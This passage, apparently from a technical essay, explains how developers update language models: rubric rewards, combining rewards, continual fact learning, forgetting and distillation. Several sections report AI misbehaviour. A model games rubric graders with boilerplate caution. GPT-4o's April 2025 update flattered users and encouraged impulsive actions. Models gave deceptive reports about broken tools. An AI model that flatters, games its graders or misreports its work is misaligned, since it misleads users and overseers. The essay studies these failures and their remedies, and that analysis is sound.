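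A rubric for the bridge question might look like this. It uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, which are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding serious errors. The careful reply recommends the method with a check, the enthusiastic reply recommends it for every large system, and the outdated reply mentions only the standard routine.

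| Criterion | Weight | Careful | Enthusiastic | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the method is faster when most coefficients are zero | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises checking the result against the standard routine | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| States that only one paper supports the method | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the paper's title | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending the method where it loses accuracy | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
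| Score | | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Before the paper came out, the rubric for this question might have required only that the reply recommend the standard routine, so the outdated reply would have scored 1. Once a specialist rewrites the criteria, the company can reuse the prompt in the next round of RL, and the careful reply will score higher than the outdated one. If a second team later confirms the method on bridges, the specialist can drop the criterion about a single paper. Each change takes one person about an hour, whereas updating a reward model would require new comparisons.

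Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medical questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and scored it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with an AI grader giving 1 to 10 points | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the grader | 31.7% |
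| RL, with rubrics an AI wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, with rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, with rubrics an AI wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpasses a grader with a reference answer, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that. The reference answers helped both kinds of grading, so much of the benefit came from expert knowledge, not the checklist format. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the main medical tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. Smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, suggest that this doesn't explain all of the improvement.

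Rubrics become less useful as a model improves. For example, a criterion might check whether a reply says that only one paper supports the method. Once every reply does, the criterion no longer separates better replies from worse ones, so it gives GRPO no training signal. *RuACT* (2026) splits such a criterion into finer ones, such as whether the reply describes the systems that the paper tested. It keeps up to three that some current replies meet and others fail, and divides the original criterion's weight among them.

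Models can also game rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as a stand-in for quality, because the score depends on what the AI grader accepts. A model might learn to add the same cautionary sentence to every reply. Combining rubrics with automatic tests gives some protection, because a well-worded reply would still need a working program. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

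Companies also grade answers by general principles. Anthropic has a long document, Claude's constitution, that describes how the model should behave. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company used this document to correct sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The company examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate doubled when users objected to Claude's first reply.

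Anthropic chose relationships because they accounted for the most cases of sycophancy. It wrote artificial scenarios modelled on the ways users had pressured Claude. The model in training gave two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6 in a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had given in. Sycophancy fell on other topics as well. Anthropic warns that many things changed between the two versions, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from these scenarios.

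A principle such as "be frank about uncertainty" can apply to thousands of findings, but it contains no facts about any of them. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. For the numerical method, a company would probably want a principle for the tone of the reply and a rubric for the conditions under which the method works.

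OpenAI has also rewarded models for admitting what they can't do. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model training tasks that were impossible because, for example, a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarding it for honestly reporting the problem. In tests with broken browsing tools, 11 per cent of the GPT-5 reasoning model's replies were deceptive, compared with 61 per cent for its predecessor, o3.

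Expert judgement can reach users quickly. In an October 2025 addendum to that document, OpenAI reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. The company says its October 3 update gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies than the default model of August 15, seven weeks earlier.

### When two rewards disagree

Companies usually combine several rewards, and a second reward can reverse how the first one ranks answers. Suppose the engineer has already decided to use the new method and hopes for approval. An honest reply that raises doubts scores 1.0 on the company's main reward and 0.2 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.9w for the flattering one. The flattering reply therefore scores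 higher once w exceeds about 0.57.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Two reward changes that are harmless separately can favour flattery when combined. A company might test an approval reward with a weight of 0.3 and find that the honest reply still scores well above the flattering one. Another team might get the same result with a different reward that favours agreement equally. When the company adds both, their combined weight is 0.6 and the flattering reply scores higher.

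GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so the narrow margin does not weaken the effect on training. In a group of four honest and four flattering replies, each honest one has an advantage of +1 when the weight is 0.5 and −1 when it is 0.6. Training therefore favors flattery in the second case as strongly as it favors honesty in the first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rewards covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules of behaviour) and whether users liked the answers.

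The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

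OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model looked good on the whole. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of other users, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

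The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

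OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, train explicitly against sycophancy, and let users choose among several default personalities. In its longer account of May 2, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, take its testers' impressions more seriously, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

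OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the reward weights or an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't check whether the thumbs data was the main cause. The invented scores above show how such a reversal can happen, and OpenAI's account is consistent with them.

### Flattery in later models

Later research supports the view that rewarding models for user approval is risky. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic replies as better, placed more trust in the sycophantic model and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings, or judges an update by how often people return, will tend to produce a more flattering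 model.

Shapira and colleagues worked out that training increases sycophancy if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with a user's false belief get higher rewards on average than those that correct it. This condition holds for weak training. With strong training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough. The effect is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's original probability of agreeing. That product is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent, so training hardly changes replies when the model already answers consistently. Replies about recent findings may be especially susceptible, because a model trained on little text about a new method has no consistent answer. The researchers propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it.

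OpenAI later scored replies for sycophancy while training GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies from the fast model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. Together with the results for Claude Opus 4.7, these figures suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy considerably when they measure it and train against it. But both companies graded their own models. Researchers also use "sycophancy" for different faults, from giving way on a fact to praising the user too much, so reducing one may leave another unchanged.

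Training a model to resist its users can go too far. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions, following their answers with expressions of doubt, appeals to authority or wrong suggestions. The assistants differed widely in how well they resisted this pressure. The benchmark also tested whether they accepted correct suggestions, and an assistant that readily changed its answers could not necessarily tell a good correction from a bad one. If an engineer correctly tells an older model that a faster method now exists, the model should look up the paper. It should still object if the engineer wants to use the method on equations that nearly repeat one another.

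## Adding knowledge without losing old abilities

A model needs further training on text about a new method before it can practise the method. This training may teach the model to repeat a finding without being able to use it, and can weaken abilities the model already had.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Further training on text works like pretraining, but the texts include the mathematicians' paper. After enough repetitions, the model will complete "The method takes a third as long as the standard routine when most of the coefficients are" with "zero". It can learn to do this without learning to recommend the method to an engineer who describes a bridge and never mentions coefficients.

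In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied this difference using invented facts, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data. One fact concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts as it cools below −10 °C. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, openly available models with 4 and 8 billion weights. After training a model on a fact, they asked it five types of question that the training had not included. The table gives shortened versions of their questions about the metal, with equivalents for the numerical method.

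| Type | The invented metal | The numerical method |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | How fast is the method when most coefficients are zero? |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | What does a user gain from the method on such equations? |
| Application | How can one make solid Zorvathine liquid? | Which routine suits these 200,000 equations, nearly all zeros? |
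| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | Would the method help to find the stresses in a large bridge? |
| Counterfactual | How does Zorvathine respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | Is the standard routine still the fastest choice here? |

The composition question about the bridge requires a second fact, that the equations for a large structure consist mostly of zeros. The counterfactual question tests whether the new fact has replaced an old belief.

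An AI grader marked every answer both strictly and leniently. Strict marking accepted only replies that answered the question. Lenient marking also accepted replies that just stated the relevant fact, for example that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C when the question was about the vessel. The gap between the two accuracies measures how often a model states the relevant fact but fails to use it.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two sets of training examples. The first repeated the same statement of a fact in two fixed formats. The second had 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, drew a consequence from it in a short scenario, or contrasted it with common knowledge. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy with the repeated statement, but 3 to 4 points higher with the varied examples.

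Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not improve the models' performance on application, composition or counterfactual questions. Some of the varied examples worked out consequences of the fact, which might have given them an unfair advantage, so the researchers also tried 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Varied examples plausibly help because they have only their meaning in common, whereas a model can learn a repeated sentence as a string of words.

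Variety may not be enough for longer chains of reasoning. In *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) taught already-trained models facts from artificial networks in which the facts were linked. The models could retrieve single facts but struggled with questions that required using several in sequence.

For the numerical method, these results suggest that a company should do more than train the model on the paper many times. It could have a second model write a few dozen short texts based on the paper, such as a summary, a dialogue between engineers, a worked example involving a bridge, a comparison with the standard routine, and a warning about equations that nearly repeat one another. Someone would have to check these texts, because training would add any errors in them to the first model's weights along with the facts.

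### What later facts do to earlier ones

Companies update their models repeatedly, so a fact also has to survive later training. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts one after another, continuing from the previous weights each time, and then tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1 per cent when they taught each fact by repeating a statement and 46 per cent when they used varied examples. Repeating the experiment with a second set of invented facts gave 2.9 and 36.8 per cent, respectively.

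The researchers then separated the effect of a fact's own training from the effect of later training. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, using either method at each stage, and repeated this for 24 different facts.

| Training on the original fact | Accuracy after ten later facts as repeated statements | Accuracy after ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
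| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model kept what it had learned depended almost entirely on the later training. A company could therefore carefully teach its model about the numerical method in July and lose the benefit in October through a careless update on another subject.

Much of the lost knowledge seems to remain in the weights. The researchers looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Training on the fact had originally made a sentence stating it more probable, and a median of 69 per cent of that increase (on a logarithmic scale) remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. The model appears to have kept a trace of the old fact but now gave other answers to questions about it. This evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of one sentence per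 fact, and the researchers did not show that they could recover the lost answers from the weights.

Supplying the fact in the prompt worked much better. After twenty rounds of training with varied examples, the model answered 77 per cent of application and composition questions correctly when the prompt contained the fact. But the training also lowered its accuracy on 100 unrelated questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, from 81 to 62 per cent.

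An earlier version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked some facts while the model learned as many as 100 later ones. It concluded that none of the remedies it tested kept earlier facts accessible, and that the context window was the reliable place for facts that must last or be combined with others. The revised version omits this conclusion, reports sequences of twenty facts, and leaves longer ones to future work, so the claim about 100 facts has less support than the paper's other claims.

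The experiment was also harsher than a commercial update. The facts mostly contradicted what the model already knew, and it learned them one at a time, whereas a company can shuffle thousands of findings together. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so part of the benefit of variety may come from smaller changes. The 1 per cent figure does not predict the result for a large model. Still, the results favour training the model enough to recognise when the numerical method might help, and using retrieval to supply the exact conditions from the paper.

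### How forgetting happens

A language model uses the same weights to translate, write code and reply politely, so changing them to make a new text more probable also affects its other abilities. Training on new text alone doesn't reveal harm to those abilities, because the data contain no examples of the old tasks. The resulting loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described in small networks in 1989.

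Training a model on a new task can damage its performance on an old one even when the two tasks do not conflict. For example, a hypothetical model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. The old task requires a = 0 and does not use b, while the new task requires a + b = 1. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally to 0.5, because raising either one helps. This solves the new task but damages performance on the old one, even though a = 0 and b = 1 would have solved both.

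In real models, the damage extends well beyond the subject of the new data. Hou and colleagues cite one study in which continued fine-tuning weakened knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and another in which training on a series of new tasks also weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and the effects of its safety training. They add that part of the measured loss can be "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. This explanation fits the traces O'Neill and colleagues found.

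*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents so that the model could answer staff questions. The model became much worse at following instructions in chat. The blogger Yiran reproduced the company's results.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 18% | 85% |
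| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, with chat examples as the rest | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

### Old data, small weight sets and limits on change

Mixing in old data, usually called replay, is the most direct remedy. In the two-weight model, a few examples of the old task would push the weight a back towards 0 whenever it drifted, and training would end at the solution that suits both tasks. This helps explain why a small share of old text was enough in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. In Thinking Machines' results, the chat examples restored 34 of the 40 points lost on instructions, but reduced what the model learned from the documents by 7 points.

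Replay works at other stages of training too. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI kept some ordinary text prediction in InstructGPT's RL stage to limit the loss of other skills. Replay requires the old data, or something close to it. A company has the text it used for pretraining, but outsiders who adapt an openly available model often don't.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, limits how much training can change a model. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves these alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training changes only the 131,000 weights in these two matrices, less than 1 per cent of the original number. If an update goes wrong, a company can remove the added weights, provided it has kept them separate.

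LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues used it in their main experiments, including the one in which accuracy fell to 1 per cent. They also tested O-LoRA, a variant that pushes each new set of added weights towards directions that earlier sets have not used. This cut the overlap between the sets by more than half, but accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7 per cent with O-LoRA and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The overlap was already tiny without O-LoRA, so it probably did not cause the forgetting.

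Other remedies limit how far training may move the existing weights. The simplest is a low learning rate, which makes the adjustment at each step smaller. Elastic weight consolidation instead estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In the two-weight model, it would hold a in place and leave b free. But estimating the importance of billions of weights for an open-ended list of abilities is far harder. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to prefer replay. It proves that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, penalties of this kind change only the speed of training, while replay changes where training ends up. Real models have many layers, so for them the proof is only suggestive.

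### Measuring change by what the model says

A large change to the weights may hardly affect a model's answers, and a small one may affect them a great deal. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the change in the answers themselves. If p(y) is the old model's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, and q(y) is the new model's, then

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

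where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models give every answer equally often, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose an engineer describes a large system of equations, and the model has only two possible answers, the standard routine or the new method. Before the update, it recommends the standard routine 80 per cent of the time.

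| Version | Standard routine | New method | KL from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| After a mild update | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| After a strong update | 1% | 99% | 3.19 |

For the strong update, the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.99), or 3.51 − 0.32. Nearly all of it comes from an answer the old model gave often and the new one almost never gives. The sum does not measure whether the change is an improvement. If most of the coefficients are zero, the model with the strong update gives the better advice.

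Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this divergence predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulation. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with RL, which used a pass-or-fail reward and, for the language tasks, GRPO. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

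Because the settings of a training run affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best results. With RL, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly the same as the model learned the new one. Fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial losses on the old ones, and the losses were largest after training on mathematics. The example solutions for fine-tuning came from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry), so the comparison is partly between training on a model's own answers and training on another model's.

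To find the cause, the researchers built a much smaller test in which they could run training hundreds of times. They took a three-layer network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothing and trained it to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing. When they plotted this forgetting against the KL divergence on the digits, the results for RL and fine-tuning fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71 per cent.

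Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the network least and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network that had already been through RL did about as well as RL. How much fine-tuning damages old abilities therefore depends on which answers the network is trained on.

Their explanation is that RL tends to find the correct behaviour closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model asked to program the numerical method writes a correct program in C 30 per cent of the time, a correct one in Fortran 10 per cent of the time, and a faulty one otherwise. RL that rewards only correctness would ideally remove the faulty programs and keep the old preference for C, giving 75 per cent C and 25 per cent Fortran. Fine-tuning on a collection of Fortran programs would ideally give 100 per cent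 Fortran. Both models are always right, but the second has changed more. With the old and new models exchanging places in the formula, the divergence is ln(2.5), or 0.92, after RL and ln(10), or 2.30, after fine-tuning. (The original order would give infinity, because the faulty programs now have a probability of zero.)

The researchers prove that RL with a pass-or-fail reward arrives at the closest solution in this reversed sense, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. The divergence is a good warning sign of forgetting, though the researchers cannot explain why a large shift on a new task should harm performance on old ones.

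### Learning from the model's own attempts

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result and looked more closely at what RL does differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, harder mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the percentage points gained on the new task and the average number lost on the other tests. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

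| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

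Fine-tuning taught instructions better than RL did but weakened other abilities more. Judges preferred the original Llama model's chat replies to GPT-4's in 41.6 per cent of comparisons. That figure fell to zero after fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzle but was 42 per cent after RL.

RL differs from this kind of fine-tuning in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested them separately. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with an older, simpler RL method usually produced smaller gains, but forgetting generally stayed low. The remaining explanation was on-policy data, which means answers written by the same version of the model that learns from them. Shenfeld and colleagues came to the same view after finding that a method that imitated the model's own correct answers, without learning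 from its mistakes, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

When a model is fine-tuned on its own answers to limit forgetting, the answers have to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers it had written before training began, and it still forgot a good deal. As its weights changed, these answers became less typical of what it would write. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model learned the task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot little or nothing. This takes less computation than RL, in which the model has to write new answers at every step.

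The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. When a small Llama model learned general knowledge, fine-tuning it on the larger model's answers produced more divergence than fine-tuning it on its own old answers (48 versus 39) but less forgetting (28.9 points lost versus 34.6). Some of the disagreement may come from pooling tasks whose typical divergences differ by a factor of ten or more. Developers can more safely use KL divergence to compare versions of the same update than to compare updates on different subjects.

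RL can also make a model forget old abilities. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to damage the old ability once the new task was far enough from what the model could already do. RL also has nothing to reward when a model always fails at a task. Ordinary fine-tuning can teach such a model the task from scratch, but it uses examples unlike anything the model would write itself.

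*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The model first attempts the task. If it fails, it is given an expert's solution and revises its own attempt, keeping whatever was right. The model then trains on the revisions that a checker accepts. For the numerical method, the model would repair its own faulty program using the mathematicians' code as a reference, and the result would still look like the model's work.

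The researchers tested this with models of 3 and 7 billion weights on three visual tasks: counting, reading clocks and reassembling pictures. The models could hardly do the last two beforehand. Revision improved scores on these tasks by an average of 56.9 points and reduced scores on earlier abilities by 1.5 points, while ordinary fine-tuning improved them by 52.9 and reduced earlier abilities by 16.6. The method depends on whether the model can repair its attempts. When the researchers withheld the final answer from the instructions for revising, models with 32 and 72 billion weights still repaired more than 94 per cent of their attempts, but the 3-billion model repaired fewer than 3 per cent. A stronger model can do the editing for a weak one, which preserves most of the advantage.

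### On-policy distillation

RL gives one score for a whole attempt, while distillation can give information about every token. In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate another called the teacher. The student usually trains on texts the teacher wrote, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar examples. In on-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines describes it, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token.

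Suppose the student writes that the new method "is always faster". It gave "always" a probability of 50 per cent at that point, but a better-informed teacher would have given it 5 per cent. The difference in logarithms is ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write "always" there. If both models gave "faster" a probability of 90 per cent, the difference for that word is zero. The average of these differences over what the student writes is a KL divergence between student and teacher, which training reduces.

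In its experiment with internal documents, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B, which still followed instructions well, as the teacher for the newly trained version. Distillation brought instruction-following back to 83 per cent, close to the original 85, and the model kept its new knowledge. A company could alternate in this way between training on new text and restoring old behaviour.

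In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra material in its context window. A model gives better answers about the method when the mathematicians' paper is in its context, and distillation trains it to give those answers without the paper. Cursor's inserted hints are a version of this. O'Neill and colleagues included self-distillation in their test with twenty facts. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13 per cent when the student learned from the teacher's answers, and 27 or 31 per cent, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, when it learned from its own. Fine-tuning on varied examples had reached 46 per cent, so for plain facts the quality of the training text may matter more than its source.

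In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found more serious limits when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. They compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees extra material such as a correct solution. SDPO learned faster at first, raising the score on competition mathematics from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, while GRPO reached 44.7. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4 per cent, and its tool use score was 9.9 per cent, below the 48.9 per cent it had started with. The model trained with GRPO finished better than it started in every category.

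The program for the numerical method illustrates their explanation. If the solution shown to the teacher is in Fortran, the teacher will favour Fortran at every word, even when the student has begun a good program in C. GRPO would reward a working program in either language. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's preferred behaviour is at least as far from the original model as the closest behaviour with the same success rate, and usually further. Consistent with this, SDPO changed the model's weights more than GRPO did. A model can therefore forget old abilities even when it trains on text it wrote itself, if the corrections push it towards a style that isn't its own.

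How the teacher was updated also affected the results. In one version, the researchers moved the teacher's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at every step, so errors could pass back and forth between the two. That version collapsed during the third task and scored near zero from then on. In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only at intervals raised the score from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers improved results in tool use, where the reasoning was short and followed a fixed format, but worsened them in mathematics and science.

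After SDPO training on mathematics, the researchers reversed part of the damage by keeping only half of the change to the weights and only its sixteen strongest components in each matrix. The score on logic puzzles, which training had lowered from 81.6 to 74.5 per cent, recovered to 79.4, but the mathematics score fell from 56.4 to 50.2.

Self-distillation can be harmless when used for a narrower purpose. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-weight model learned from a teacher version of itself to reason more briefly, and kept its performance. But this was an initial experiment that changed only one behaviour, whereas the failures in *Denser ≠ Better* were worst after several tasks in a row.

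### From small models to the largest

The experiments by O'Neill, Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues used language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and no one has published a comparison of this kind for the largest commercial models. Evidence on how forgetting changes with model size is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry fine-tuning on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off in all three, although they mention earlier work in which larger models forgot less.

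Developers of large models have adopted some of these methods. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used on-policy distillation to train its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten specialised teachers, and the developers of Qwen3 reported that the method took about a tenth of the computing time of RL. The newsletter Interconnects reports that NVIDIA did this twice, with fresh teachers the second time. Microsoft instead combined the skills of several specialised versions of MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on their written solutions, then ran a final round of RL. On-policy distillation is therefore workable at scale, though companies can do without it. It is unclear from these examples how much each model forgot, because nobody has published the same model trained both ways.

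The general direction of the findings probably holds at large companies too. Training on old data helps a model of any size keep its old abilities, and the advantage of training on a model's own answers appeared in a three-layer network, a robot controller and two families of language models. The exact figures are much less likely to hold, because a large company trains on far more varied data, can replay its own pretraining text and has the money to try many settings. Larger models are also better at revising their own failed attempts, so the approach of Zhang and colleagues should be more useful to companies that have such models.

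### What to measure before and after an update

A developer needs to compare the new model's results with the old model's on the same questions. For the numerical method, the most useful reference points are the old model without the paper and the old model with the paper in its context window. O'Neill and colleagues used the same two reference points, and their original model scored 4 per cent without the fact and 91 per cent with it under lenient marking. If the updated model scores far below the old model with the paper in context, the developer may do better to rely on retrieval.

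The questions should test whether the model can use a finding as well as recall it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, which introduces a test called ImprintBench, lists abilities beyond memorising: correcting outdated beliefs, following indirect references, combining new facts with old knowledge, bringing up a fact when it is only implicitly relevant, and recognising gaps in one's own knowledge. An engineer's question about why a bridge simulation is slow tests whether the model brings up the method without being asked about it. A question about how the method performs on a kind of equation that the method's paper never mentions tests whether the model recognises a gap in its knowledge, and the right answer is that nobody has published a result.

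Old abilities need separate scores, since an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Anyone who tested Thinking Machines' model only on its knowledge of the documents would have considered it a success. The tests should cover conversation, instruction following, safety, subjects unrelated to the update, and facts from earlier updates. Developers can also track the KL divergence on prompts about the new subject during training, which takes little compute. A sudden rise is a reason to stop and run the full set of tests.

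When a score falls, the developer can put the missing fact in the prompt or reword the question to check whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. If the model then answers correctly, a little replay or distillation may be enough to restore the score.

Detecting a small drop in ability takes many test questions. If two equally good versions each answer about 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, their scores can differ by about 3.5 percentage points by chance. The comparison is more sensitive if both versions answer the same questions and the developer looks only at those on which they differ. Even then, one-point losses may go unnoticed in several successive updates and add up, so the developer should also compare every new version with a much older checkpoint.

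## Testing an update and deciding whether to release it

A model that has learned to apply the new numerical method may also have become worse at French, easier to talk into helping with a crime, or less honest about its own work. The company has to test for these faults before release. It also has to be able to restore the old version, because testing won't catch every fault.

### From checkpoint to general release

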